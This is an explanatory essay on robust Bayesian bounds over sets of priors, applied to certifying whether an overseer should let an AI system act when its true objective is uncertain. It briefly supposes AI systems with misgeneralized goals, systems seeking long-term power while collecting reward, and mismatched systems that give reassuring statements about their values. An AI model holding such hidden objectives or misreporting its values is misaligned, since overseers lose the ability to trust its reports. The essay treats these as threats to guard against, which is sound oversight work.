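# Worst-case bounds over sets of priors, and whether they can certify AI decisions when the objective is uncertain

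## Priors, objectives and what a certificate would claim

Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The most important input here is the prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence is considered. An ordinary Bayesian analysis uses one prior to calculate one posterior, the probability after the evidence, while a robust analysis repeats the calculation for every prior in a set and reports the smallest and largest results. If even the least favourable result supports the decision, nobody needs to settle which prior in the set was correct.

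Assessors of safety-critical software already use bounds of this kind. AI developers have a related problem. They cannot determine by inspection what objective their training has produced, and they would like some assurance that a decision is right whatever that objective is.

### Odds, evidence and expected utility

Bayes' rule is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse whose odds of winning are 7-to-5 has a 7/12 chance, to borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003). Evidence changes odds by multiplication:

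posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* works through a medical example. One patient in five has a disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A test comes out positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds by 3, giving 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Only the ratio matters, so a positive result from a test that flagged 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy would be equally strong evidence. Evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

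This form keeps the prior and the evidence in separate factors. Two doctors who disagree about how common the disease is can still agree that the test multiplies the odds by 3, in which case they disagree only about the prior.

Expected utility is the standard tool for using probabilities to choose an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The decision-maker assigns each possible consequence a number, its utility. For each action, they multiply each consequence's utility by its probability and add up the products. The best action is the one with the highest total. The same entry lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the theory. They are a challenge because the calculation needs one number for each probability, and often there isn't a good reason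 to pick one.

### A set of priors

Someone might put the probability that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 at 0.75, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) questions why the answer should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001 or 0.7497. A set of priors, also called a credal set, avoids this false precision by including every prior compatible with what is known. The entry compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one complete and precise opinion. When evidence arrives, each member applies Bayes' rule separately.

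In the medical case, suppose the doctor knows only that between 10% and 30% of patients have the disease. A positive test triples the odds, so the lowest prior goes from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, or 25%, and the highest goes from 3 to 7 to 9 to 7, or about 56%. These are the lower and upper posteriors. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, interpret the lower one as a guarantee that the hypothesis is at least that credible "no matter which prior" in the set one assumes. They bound the expected loss of an action in the same way, which connects the method to decisions. They distinguish this global approach from a local one, which measures how much the answer changes when the prior shifts very slightly. A local measure is of little help to someone who suspects that the prior is badly wrong.

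Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, distinguishes two interpretations of such a set. In the first, every prior in the set has to be a sensible opinion in its own right. In the second, only the set as a whole has to be a reasonable representation of partial ignorance, and individual priors may be odd. The calculations are much the same, but an analyst would defend the set differently under each interpretation, and defending it becomes awkward when the subject is an AI system about which nobody has well-founded opinions.

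The idea has a long history. George Boole denied in 1854 that any numerical standard could capture the strength of an expectation, and John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* covers this history from Keynes onwards. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good wrote as though people had precise probabilities in a "black box" and could extract only inequalities from it. The philosopher Isaac Levi, by contrast, thought a person might know their own mind perfectly well and still conclude that the evidence did not warrant a definite number. Among statisticians, Peter Huber derived the exact range of posterior probabilities for one important class of priors in 1973, and James Berger set out the robust Bayesian viewpoint at length in 1984. Peter Walley's 1991 book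 *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gathered and extended much of this work and is largely responsible for the name "imprecise probability".

### Reward, objective and stated values

To apply any of this to an AI system, we have to be clear about what the hypotheses describe, because it is easy to confuse the reward, the objective and the stated values.

The reward is the score that training uses. Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever internal tendencies led to high-scoring behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a simplified coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases its program passes plus a score from a separate reward model. The developer chose that formula and can inspect it.

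The objective is what the system's choices actually promote, including in situations that never came up in training. It isn't written down anywhere, and it can differ from what the developer wanted in two ways. First, the reward can be faulty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend. For example, if some of the coding agent's test cases contain errors, an agent that also satisfies the erroneous tests will outscore one that only writes correct code. Second, a system can competently pursue an undesired goal even when its specification is correct, as Shah, Varma and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with examples from several kinds of deep learning system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that received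 reward if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, a goal that nearly always coincided with the intended one during training but diverged from it afterwards.

Watching a system in training may not be enough to infer its objective. In the coin game, "collect the coin" and "reach the end" predict almost exactly the same training behaviour. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and even a long record of good behaviour leaves the odds close to the prior odds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes more generally that a wide variety of goals can induce the same behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives candidates for more capable systems: an AI might want reward itself, want long-term power and collect reward as a means to it, or have a patchwork of narrower drives that happens to score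 well. All of them could behave alike in training and very differently once deployed.

A forecast of a system's motivations therefore depends heavily on the prior. The original post on the behavioral selection model accepts this, and uses "implicit priors" over motivations as a catch-all for influences other than the selection pressure of reward. It compares forecasting motivations to Bayesian inference, where the forecast should come from the posterior and not simply from whichever motivation earned the most reward. Economists have a similar problem. Giacomini and colleagues study models in which the data never update one component of the prior, however much there is, and the methods they review replace that component with a set of priors. This seems the best argument for applying sets of priors to AI objectives. The parallel is incomplete, though, because economists have a mathematical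 space of possible parameter values to work with, and nobody has an agreed space of possible objectives.

The third item is stated values, meaning those a system professes when asked or those its developer's published specification assigns to it. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) plays a similar role, though OpenAI acknowledged in it that its production models did not yet fully reflect the text. OpenAI has since measured compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models, which newer models have replaced.

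A system's stated values can differ from its objective without any lying, because the system could report its values honestly and be wrong about them. The January 2026 text of Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* includes models' limited knowledge of themselves among the causes of unsafe behaviour, alongside overtly or subtly harmful values. Researchers have begun to measure stated values and objectives separately. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests each of five problematic motives both in a model's open responses and in its decisions in realistic situations.

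### Two different questions

Uncertainty about an AI system's objective can mean two things, depending on who is uncertain.

(a) An overseer wants to know what the system's objective is, and treats what the system says as evidence.

(b) The system itself has to decide while unsure what its objective is or ought to be.

The first is ordinary inference from outside the system. The overseer has fixed utilities, and the system's objective is a hidden fact that affects outcomes. The method is the same whether or not the system has any uncertainty of its own.

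The second needs a particular kind of system. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a system has a posterior over its own objective only if its designers specified the objective as an unknown quantity for it to estimate. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a machine tries to serve a human's preferences without knowing at the start what they are. According to the paper, current post-training optimises behaviour against fixed stand-ins for reward and specifies no such unknown. A chatbot may be able to explain that training shaped its goals, perhaps imperfectly, but being able to recite this does not give it a probability distribution that enters into its choices.

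Question (b) also has a difficulty that does not arise for (a). If the hypotheses are rival utility functions, averaging over them requires a common scale, which must specify how much one unit of the first objective is worth in units of the second. For present systems, (a) is the practical question, while (b) mostly concerns designs that someone might build.

### A worked example

Suppose an overseer has to decide whether to let an AI system carry out a consequential task on its own. The overseer asks the system about its values, and the system describes values that fit its published specification. Let H1 be the hypothesis that the system's objective matches its stated values, and H2 the hypothesis that it does not. The numbers below are chosen to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real system.

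| | H1: objective matches stated values | H2: objective does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Base prior | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the observed statement | 1 | 0.1 |
| Utility if the system acts | +10 | −100 |
| Utility if the overseer withholds permission | 0 | 0 |

If H1 has probability p, the expected utility of acting is 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100. Withholding has utility 0 whatever happens, so acting is better when p exceeds 100/110, or about 0.909. This threshold is equivalent to odds of 10 to 1 in favor of H1, because the possible loss is ten times the possible gain.

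Before the system outputs anything, the odds of H1 are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9, just short of the odds needed to justify acting. Acting has an expected utility of −1, so the overseer should withhold.

The statement is ten times more probable under H1 than under H2, so it multiplies the odds of H1 by 10, to 90. The probability of H1 is then 90/91, or about 0.989, and the expected utility of acting rises to roughly 8.8. With this single prior, acting is the better choice by a wide margin.

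The reversal depends entirely on the 0.1 in the second row of the table, which is the assumed probability that a system with a mismatched objective would produce the reassuring statement. If such a system always produced it, the likelihood ratio would be 1, the odds would stay at 9, and the overseer would go back to withholding.

### What the certificate would claim

A single prior gives a single answer, and an overseer who doubts the 0.9 has reason to want more. A certificate would be a proof of the following claim:

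For every prior in the declared set, the recommended action has a posterior expected utility at least as high as that of every listed alternative.

Each comparison uses the same prior for both actions. In the example, withholding is the only alternative to acting, so whether an action has a certificate depends only on the posterior of H1. Acting has a certificate if the lower posterior is at least 10/11, and withholding has one if the upper posterior is at most 10/11. If some priors in the set give posteriors above 10/11 and others give posteriors below it, neither action has a certificate, and the overseer needs another rule for choosing.

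Both occurrences of "every" have limits. The first covers only the declared set, and the proof cannot establish coverage, meaning that the set contains the correct distribution. The second covers only the alternatives someone thought to list. Suppose the overseer could also have ordered a supervised trial run, worth +9 under H1 and 0 under H2. On the base prior, after the statement, the trial has an expected utility of about 8.9, slightly more than acting outright. A certificate for acting over withholding would still be valid, but an overseer who relied on it to act would be choosing a worse option than the trial.

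## How the worst-case posterior over a set of priors is computed

Whether acting has a certificate depends on the lower posterior of H1. Most sets of priors are infinite, so we cannot update the priors one at a time. The structure of Bayes' rule narrows the search for the worst prior to a few candidates, and for some sets a formula gives it directly.

### A ratio of two linear quantities

Write θ for a hypothesis, π(θ) for its prior probability, f(θ) for the probability of the observed evidence under θ, and g(θ) for the quantity of interest. To get the posterior probability of H1, set g to 1 under H1 and 0 elsewhere. To get an action's expected utility, set g to its utility. Then

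posterior expectation of g = Σ g(θ) f(θ) π(θ) ÷ Σ f(θ) π(θ)

with integrals in place of sums when the hypotheses form a continuum. The top and the bottom are each linear in the prior: if we mix two priors half and half, each sum becomes the average of its two earlier values. The quotient is not linear, and that is the whole computational difficulty. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, takes over Berger's name for such quantities, "ratio-linear".

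The posterior of a mixture of two priors is a weighted average of their separate posteriors, where each weight is proportional to the prior's share in the mixture times the probability it gave to the evidence. An average lies within the range of the values it averages, so a mixture is never worse than both of its ingredients. The worst case therefore lies at an extreme point of the set, meaning a member that is not itself a mixture of other members. If the set has finitely many extreme points, it is enough to apply Bayes' rule at each of them, as *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 2013) does. The usual assumption that credal sets are convex does not affect the bounds, because adding every possible mixture to a set leaves both unchanged.

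The computation requires the evidence to have positive probability under every prior in the set, since otherwise the quotient is undefined. *Irrelevance and Independence Relations in Quasi-Bayesian Networks* (2013) checks this first. If the lower probability of the evidence is zero, the lower posterior is zero.

### Guess, solve, update

Lavine shows why moving prior weight to the hypotheses where g is largest can fail to give the highest posterior expectation. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, with prior probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first toss lands tails. The probability of heads on the next toss is then about 0.129. Moving the prior weight on the 0.8 hypothesis to the 0.9 hypothesis lowers this probability to about 0.122. A coin with a 0.9 chance of heads rarely lands tails, so updating on the first toss removes most of the weight moved to that hypothesis.

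The worst-case prior has to balance the value of g against the likelihood, and linearisation finds the balance. The posterior expectation exceeds some number q exactly when

Σ (g(θ) − q) f(θ) π(θ) > 0

because we can multiply through by the denominator, which is positive. The left side is linear in the prior. To find the upper bound:

1. Guess a value q.
2. Find the prior in the set that makes the sum above as large as possible.
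3. If the maximum is positive, the upper bound is above q. If it is negative, the bound is below q. If it is zero, q is the bound.
4. Update the guess and repeat.

For the lower bound, minimise the sum in step 2 instead.

Lavine updates the guess by bisection, keeping an interval that contains the answer and halving it each time. Dinkelbach's method, published in 1967 for ratios in general, uses the posterior value under the prior found in step 2 as the next guess. *Distributed Adaptive Signal Fusion for Fractional Programs* (2023) explains that this amounts to Newton's root-finding method, and *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm* shows that it converges faster than linearly. Work on networks of imprecise probabilities, such as *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013), calls the equation behind both methods the generalised Bayes rule.

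We can apply Dinkelbach's method to the coin example, with a weight of 0.8 fixed on the 0.1 coin and the other 0.2 free to go anywhere. With a first guess of q = 0.129, the quantity (g − q)f is about −0.026 for the 0.1 coin, 0.134 for the 0.8 coin and 0.077 for the 0.9 coin. The 0.8 coin has the largest value, so it gets all the free weight, which raises the posterior probability of heads to about 0.137. A second round gives the same prior and a maximum of zero, so 0.137 is the upper bound.

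Dinkelbach's method and bisection err differently when stopped early. Every guess in Dinkelbach's method is the posterior value under some member of the set, so when minimising, the guesses approach the answer from above. Chen, Zheng and Xia (2025), in *Accelerated Dinkelbach Method*, describe the classical method as producing a decreasing sequence of upper bounds, and contrast it with a 1991 variant that closes in from both sides. An unfinished run of the classical method therefore gives a value for the lower posterior that is too high, and an analyst relying on it might certify an action that the worst prior would rule out. With bisection, the lower end of the interval is always safe to report, provided the analyst solves each linear problem exactly. Lavine also suggests allowing for rounding error before moving either end.

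If the analyst only wants a certificate, and not the bound itself, one round is enough. Take g to be the difference between the two actions' utilities, set q to 0, and check that the minimum of the sum is not negative. In the overseer's example, with prior probability p on H1, the sum for acting against withholding is

10 × 1 × p − 100 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is at least zero whenever p is at least 0.5. The sum already includes the likelihoods, so the overseer can use the prior to test whether to act, without calculating any posterior.

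### Contamination

A contamination class suits an analyst who has a base prior but does not fully trust it. Each prior in the class is a mixture of the base prior, with weight 1 − ε, and another distribution, called the contamination, with weight ε. Pericchi describes ε as the assessed amount of error in the base prior. The analyst must choose the base prior, ε and which contaminations to allow. The simplest choice is to allow any distribution.

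With that choice, the worst contamination for a hypothesis A puts all of ε on one rival, whichever rival made the evidence most probable. This gives the formulas that Huber derived in 1973 and that Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, prove again:

lower posterior of A = P ÷ (1 + cR)

upper posterior of A = (P + cS) ÷ (1 + cS)

Here P is the posterior of A under the base prior, and c is ε/(1 − ε). R is the highest probability of the evidence under any hypothesis outside A, divided by the probability of the evidence under the base prior. S is the same ratio for hypotheses inside A.

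In this example, the overseer's base prior on H1 is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. The prior on H1 ranges from 0.81, if all the contamination goes to H2, to 0.91, if it all goes to H1. Under the base prior, the reassuring statement has probability 0.91, so R is 0.1/0.91, or about 0.11, and c is 1/9. The lower posterior is 0.989/1.012, or about 0.977, and the upper is about 0.990. Both are well above the threshold of 10/11. Even under the worst prior, acting has an expected utility of about 7.5, against 0 for withholding, so acting is certified over this set.

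That calculation varied only the split between H1 and H2 and kept the assumption that mismatched systems produce the statement 10% of the time. Al-Labadi and Evans treat these as two separate sources of sensitivity: the prior on the quantity of interest, and the prior on everything else given that quantity. The second can matter far more. Suppose H2 also includes a kind of system that always produces the reassuring statement, to which the base prior gives no weight. If the contamination can put weight on it, R rises tenfold to about 1.1, and the lower posterior drops to 0.881. Acting now then has a worst-case expected utility of about −3 and is no longer certified, although ε is still 0.1.

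Analysts often shrink a contamination class by admitting only well-behaved distributions, such as those with a single peak. *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors* similarly restricts density ratio classes, the next kind of set, to symmetric and single-peaked priors. It finds that its results for one parameter do not extend well to several. A list of possible objectives has no natural order, so it is hard to see what a single peak would mean for it.

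### Density ratios and the robustness radius

A density ratio class limits how far the relative weights of hypotheses can move. The analyst specifies a lower function l and an upper function u over the hypotheses, and a prior belongs to the class if some multiple of it fits between them. When l is positive everywhere, this is the same as bounding the ratio of prior weights for every pair of hypotheses. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, give the bounds for any event, and after evidence arrives they become

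lower posterior of A = L(A) ÷ (L(A) + U(not A))

upper posterior of A = U(A) ÷ (U(A) + L(not A))

where L(A) is the total of l(θ)f(θ) over the hypotheses in A, and U(A) is the total of u(θ)f(θ). The worst-case prior simply holds A down to its lower limit and pushes everything else up to its upper limit.

The class also keeps its form under updating. Applying Bayes' rule to every member gives another density ratio class, whose limits are the old ones multiplied by the likelihood. An analyst can therefore process new evidence by updating only the two limit functions. Wang and colleagues credit Wasserman with proving in 1992 that no other kind of class is closed both under updating and under dropping parameters that are not of interest.

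For the overseer, let l be the base prior and u be k times the base prior. The prior odds of H1, which were 9, can then range from 9/k to 9k.

| Declared set | Prior on H1 | Posterior on H1 | Worst expected utility of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, ε = 0.1 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.977 to 0.990 | 7.5 |
| Density ratio, k = 3 | 0.75 to 0.964 | 0.968 to 0.996 | 6.5 |
| Density ratio, k = 9 | 0.5 to 0.988 | 0.909 to 0.999 | 0 |

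Acting is strictly better than withholding while k is below 9, and at 9 the worst prior makes them equal. The value 9 is the robustness radius, which is the largest distortion of the base prior, in a stated measure, that leaves the decision unchanged. With two hypotheses, the radius is the base odds times the likelihood ratio, divided by the odds that the decision requires, which here gives 9 × 10 ÷ 10 = 9.

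With a radius, the overseer does not have to choose k in advance, but must still judge whether a ninefold error in the prior odds is plausible. The radius also covers only errors in the prior, not errors in the likelihoods. If mismatched systems actually produced the reassuring statement half the time, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and the radius only 1.8.

The choice of measure also matters. Acting loses its advantage when the prior on H1 falls below 0.5, and we can express that boundary as a density ratio of 9, a contamination of 4/9, or a relative entropy of about 0.51. (Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and Giacomini and colleagues review sets containing every prior within a given relative entropy of a benchmark.) The measures stop agreeing once we bring back the system that always produces the reassuring statement and has no weight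 in the base prior. The contamination radius falls from 4/9 to about 0.07, but the density ratio radius remains 9 because k times zero is zero, so no prior in the class can give that system any weight. Someone who quotes a radius of 9 has therefore ruled such systems out, perhaps without noticing.

Evidence narrows these ranges only if it discriminates between the hypotheses that the priors disagree about. In one of Lavine's examples, the base prior for the success rate of repeated trials is uniform between 0 and 1, and the prior density may be anywhere from half to twice its base value. Lavine's class differs slightly from the one above because the limits apply to priors that already add up to 1. The largest probability of success on the next trial is 0.669 with no data and 0.560 after ten successes and ten failures. With only two hypotheses, by contrast, evidence multiplies the lowest and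 highest odds by the same amount. The reassuring statement moves the overseer's whole range upwards, but the highest odds remain k² times the lowest, however much more evidence is added.

Pericchi warns that choosing l and u is the difficult part. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure by Rinderknecht and others. An expert gives ranges for several quantiles of the parameter, the analyst chooses a family of shapes for the two limits, and a computer finds the smallest class of priors consistent with those ranges. This works for one parameter, but combining separately chosen limits for many parameters makes the class much larger than intended.

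### Moment and quantile constraints

The third family uses an expert's bounds on a few prior probabilities or averages. A quantile constraint bounds the prior probability of a region, and a moment constraint bounds the prior average of a function. Assessors of safety-critical software use such constraints because an engineer may be able to defend one probability but not a whole distribution. Pericchi finds quantile classes natural to elicit but objects that they admit very wild priors.

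Linear programming, the standard technique for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can handle these classes after a change of variables. Betrò, Bodini and Guglielmi (2006), in *Generalized moment theory and Bayesian robustness analysis for hierarchical mixture models*, divide all the prior weights by the probability that the prior gives to the evidence. With the new weights, the denominator of Bayes' rule equals 1, so only the linear numerator has to be maximised. The resulting problem is called semi-infinite because it has finitely many constraints but possibly infinitely many hypotheses that could carry weight. With m constraints, if a worst-case prior exists, there is one that puts all its weight on at most m + 1 hypotheses. Pericchi's objection is essentially that nobody would hold such a concentrated prior as an opinion.

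Every linear programme has a companion problem, its dual, and for certification the dual is the more valuable of the two. Suppose the constraints say that certain functions h₁, …, hₘ have a prior average of at most zero. The analyst looks for a number b and non-negative multipliers b₁, …, bₘ such that

b f(θ) + b₁ h₁(θ) + … + bₘ hₘ(θ) ≥ g(θ) f(θ)

for every hypothesis θ. Averaging both sides over any prior in the set gives a proof that the posterior expectation of g is at most b. The multipliers need not be the best possible. Any that satisfy the inequality everywhere give a valid bound, and Betrò and colleagues set out conditions under which the best ones give the exact answer.

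Suppose the overseer accepts only two claims about the prior: that H2 has a probability of at most 0.19, and that mismatched systems produce the reassuring statement at most 10% of the time on average. An individual mismatched system may produce it with any probability t from 0 to 1. To bound the posterior probability of H2 from above, we set g to 1 under H2 and 0 under H1. The first constraint function is −0.19 under H1 and 0.81 under H2. The second is 0 under H1 and t − 0.1 under H2.

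The values b = 0.023, b₁ = 0.121 and b₂ = 0.977 satisfy the inequality for every hypothesis. Under H1 it requires 0.023 − 0.19 × 0.121 to be at least zero, and the difference is 0.00001. Under H2 the terms in t cancel, which leaves 0.81 × 0.121 − 0.1 × 0.977, or 0.00031. The posterior of H2 is therefore at most 0.023, and the posterior of H1 at least 0.977, under all of the infinitely many allowed priors. Anyone can check this with a calculator, without trusting the software that found the three numbers, and I think a certificate should meet that standard.

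The same check is harder when the hypotheses form a complicated space. Betrò and colleagues note that infinite-dimensional problems need a finite approximation in practice. If a computer tests the inequality only on a grid of hypotheses, it may miss a point where the inequality fails, so the bound is no longer guaranteed. *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints* (2026) uses a different method for constraints on the probabilities of regions. It divides the space into the pieces that the regions define, solves a separate Dinkelbach problem in each, and proves that the worst case is the only root of the combined equation.

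An exact bound can also be useless. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, discuss cases where finitely many constraints leave the posterior bounds as wide as possible.

### Derivatives at the base prior

Differentiating the posterior at the base prior takes less computation and shows how quickly the posterior changes with the prior. *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics (Rejoinder)* (2023) points out that automatic differentiation can compute the necessary formulas with hardly any extra work. The approximation is accurate for small changes. In the overseer's example, the posterior of H1 initially falls by about 0.109 per unit of contamination towards H2, which gives an estimate of 0.978 at ε = 0.1, compared with the exact value of 0.977.

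The linear approximation is badly wrong at larger values of ε. It puts the point where acting stops being the better choice at about ε = 0.73, but the true limit is 0.44. At ε = 0.6, it gives acting a worst-case expected utility of +1.6, but the correct figure is −6.6. The posterior curves downwards as weight moves to H2, so the approximation's error here always favours acting.

Derivatives have other weaknesses. In an exchange published in *Static sensitivity analysis*, Dan Simpson warned that a linear approximation depends on how the analyst parameterises the model, so two people can get different answers to the same question. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995) showed in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference* that, unless the analyst restricts the class of priors, several proposed diagnostics grow without limit as data accumulate, and grow faster when the model has more parameters.

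### Larger models

With many uncertain quantities, exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so analysts use approximations. The usefulness of an approximation depends on whether it lies above or below the true value. Every prior that a search examines belongs to the set, so the true lower posterior is at or below the lowest value found. If the search finds a prior under which withholding beats acting, acting cannot be certified. If it finds none, the overseer has learned very little, because the search may have missed the bad prior. A certificate needs an outer bound, which is guaranteed to lie at or below the true minimum.

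A Bayesian network describes many variables by giving each one a table of probabilities that depends on a few others. A credal network replaces some of these tables with sets of tables. Cozman's exact method runs an ordinary Bayesian-network calculation for every combination of corners of these sets, so twenty sets with two corners each require more than a million runs. Cozman also describes gradient methods and a variant of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, but these are guaranteed only to reach a local optimum. Combining Lavine's method with a global optimiser would give the correct bound, although Cozman had not yet tested how practical this was.

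Cozman's other exact method allows every joint distribution compatible with the local sets, including those that violate the network's independence relations, which makes the problem a linear programme. The bounds from this larger set are also valid outer bounds for the smaller set that respects independence, though they may be much wider. The number of unknowns in the programme still grows exponentially with the number of uncertain tables.

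Sometimes only one of the two bounds is hard to compute. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) computes ranges for the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its labels. The upper bound is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle reliably, but the lower bound is generally not convex and may require a computationally intensive search along the boundary of the set. An overseer who wants assurance that a probability is high enough needs the lower bound.

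Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, offer three methods for computing bounds in one programming language, which makes them easy to compare. A programmer writes a model with ordinary coin flips and flips whose bias is unknown, and the software compiles both into the same compact diagram. The first method tries every combination of extreme biases for the unknown flips. It is exact, but the amount of computation doubles with each unknown flip, and they note that computing tight bounds is intractable in general.

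The second method is gradient search, which follows the slope of the expected score towards its worst value. The problem is not convex, so the search can stop at a local minimum. In a test on urns with increasing numbers of colours, the optimiser stayed accurate only up to nine colours. In another example, a robot crosses a road in two moves. It scores 10 for reaching the far side, −10 for ending in the middle and 0 for ending where it started. The published search result gives 4.5 as the worst expected score, but this cannot be the minimum under the dynamics printed beside it. Those dynamics put the chance of moving forward on each move between 0.5 and 0.8, and allow the chance of moving backwards to be zero. If the robot has a 0.5 chance of moving forward on both moves and never moves backwards, it reaches the far side with probability 0.25 and ends in the middle with probability 0.5, for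 an expected score of −2.5. The published result may come from a run with different dynamics.

The third method, interval arithmetic, carries a lower and an upper limit through every step of the calculation. It needs only one pass, and its bounds always enclose the true range. They can be loose because the method does not track when two quantities depend on the same unknown flip. In one small program, the gains and losses cancel, so the expected score is 0 whatever the bias, but interval arithmetic returns a range from −5 to 5. An overseer could safely rely on such a bound when it favours acting, but the bound would often be too loose to favour any option.

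For models so complex that nobody can write down the likelihood, Wang and colleagues use amortised inference. They train neural networks on simulated data to approximate the posterior for any new dataset with little extra computation. The robust analysis of a density ratio class needs only the class's two limits, so it takes about as much computation as two ordinary analyses. They also use the networks to check for conflict between the priors and the data. *Global robust Bayesian analysis in large models* (Ho, 2023) uses simulation and an approximate likelihood to bound posterior means over all priors within a given relative entropy of the original. In both cases the formula for the bound is sound, but its inputs are estimates. Without a proven limit on the estimation error, the result is not a guaranteed outer bound, and an overseer should be especially wary of it when the lower posterior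 is only just above the threshold.

A sensible procedure is to run an outer bound and a search together. If the outer bound on the lower posterior of H1 is at least 10/11, the action is certified and the search is unnecessary. If the search finds a prior in the set that gives H1 a posterior below 10/11, the action cannot be certified for that set. If neither happens, the overseer can run a more exact calculation or treat the action as uncertified.

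## How a range of posteriors settles a decision

When the best action differs across the priors in a set, no action has a certificate, but the overseer still has to choose. Suppose mismatched systems would produce the reassuring statement as often as matched ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and with the contamination class at ε = 0.1, the posterior of H1 keeps the prior's range of 0.81 to 0.91. If p is the probability of H1, letting the system act has an expected value of 110p − 100, which runs from −10.9 to 0.1, while withholding permission has a value of 0. Withholding is therefore better under priors that put H1 below 10/11 (about 0.909), and acting is better only under the few that put it between there and 0.91.

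### Five decision rules

Maximin expected utility, which statisticians call Gamma-maximin, scores each action by its lowest expected utility over the set and picks the action with the highest score. Acting scores −10.9 and withholding scores 0, so the overseer withholds.

Minimax regret instead compares actions by their regret, which is how far an action's expected utility under a prior falls short of the best action's under that same prior. It selects the action whose largest regret across the priors is smallest. Acting has a largest regret of 10.9 and withholding has one of 0.1, so minimax regret also selects withholding.

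The remaining rules eliminate actions and may leave more than one. E-admissibility keeps every action that is best under at least one prior. Maximality drops an action only if a single alternative beats it under every prior. Interval dominance drops an action only if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative. Here all three permit both acting and withholding, although acting is best only under priors in the top hundredth of the range.

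With only two actions, E-admissibility and maximality always agree. To separate the rules, *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) uses a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7 and six options with different payoffs. The paper does not cover minimax regret, but that rule is easy to add.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected gain | Rules that permit it |
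|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximin, minimax regret, maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

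Interval dominance does not rule out option 6, because its range overlaps all the others. Option 1 beats it at every allowed probability of heads, but this is visible only when the two are compared under the same prior. Option 5 is the choice under both maximin and minimax regret, although it is not the best option under any prior in the set. Troffaes points out that choosing option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 with probability 80% gives an expected 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is better than option 5's certain 2.35.

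Certifying an action requires more than any of these rules. An action can be certified exactly when its largest regret is zero, and none of the six options meets that condition. Maximin, by contrast, usually returns a single action even when the set contains every possible distribution. Troffaes notes that narrowing the set can only shorten the lists that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance produce, but that maximin lacks this property. If an analyst reports only that an action is the maximin choice, the overseer can't tell whether it is best under every prior in the set.

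The rules also differ in how much computation they require. With n actions, interval dominance needs 2n bounds and maximality needs n² − n. Every maximal or E-admissible action also survives interval dominance, so Troffaes suggests using interval dominance first to discard the clearly bad actions. To certify one chosen action, an analyst needs only n − 1 bounds, one for each alternative.

### Adding "ask a human"

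Suppose the statement is again the informative one, with a likelihood ratio of 10, and the overseer has a third option, which is to ask a human to review the task first. This option is worth +9 under H1, because review causes some delay, and −2 under H2, because the reviewer occasionally misses a problem. Its expected utility is 11p − 2.

| Action | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Largest regret |
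|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 8.92 |
| Act | 7.48 | 8.92 | 1.27 |
| Ask a human | 8.75 | 8.89 | 0.03 |

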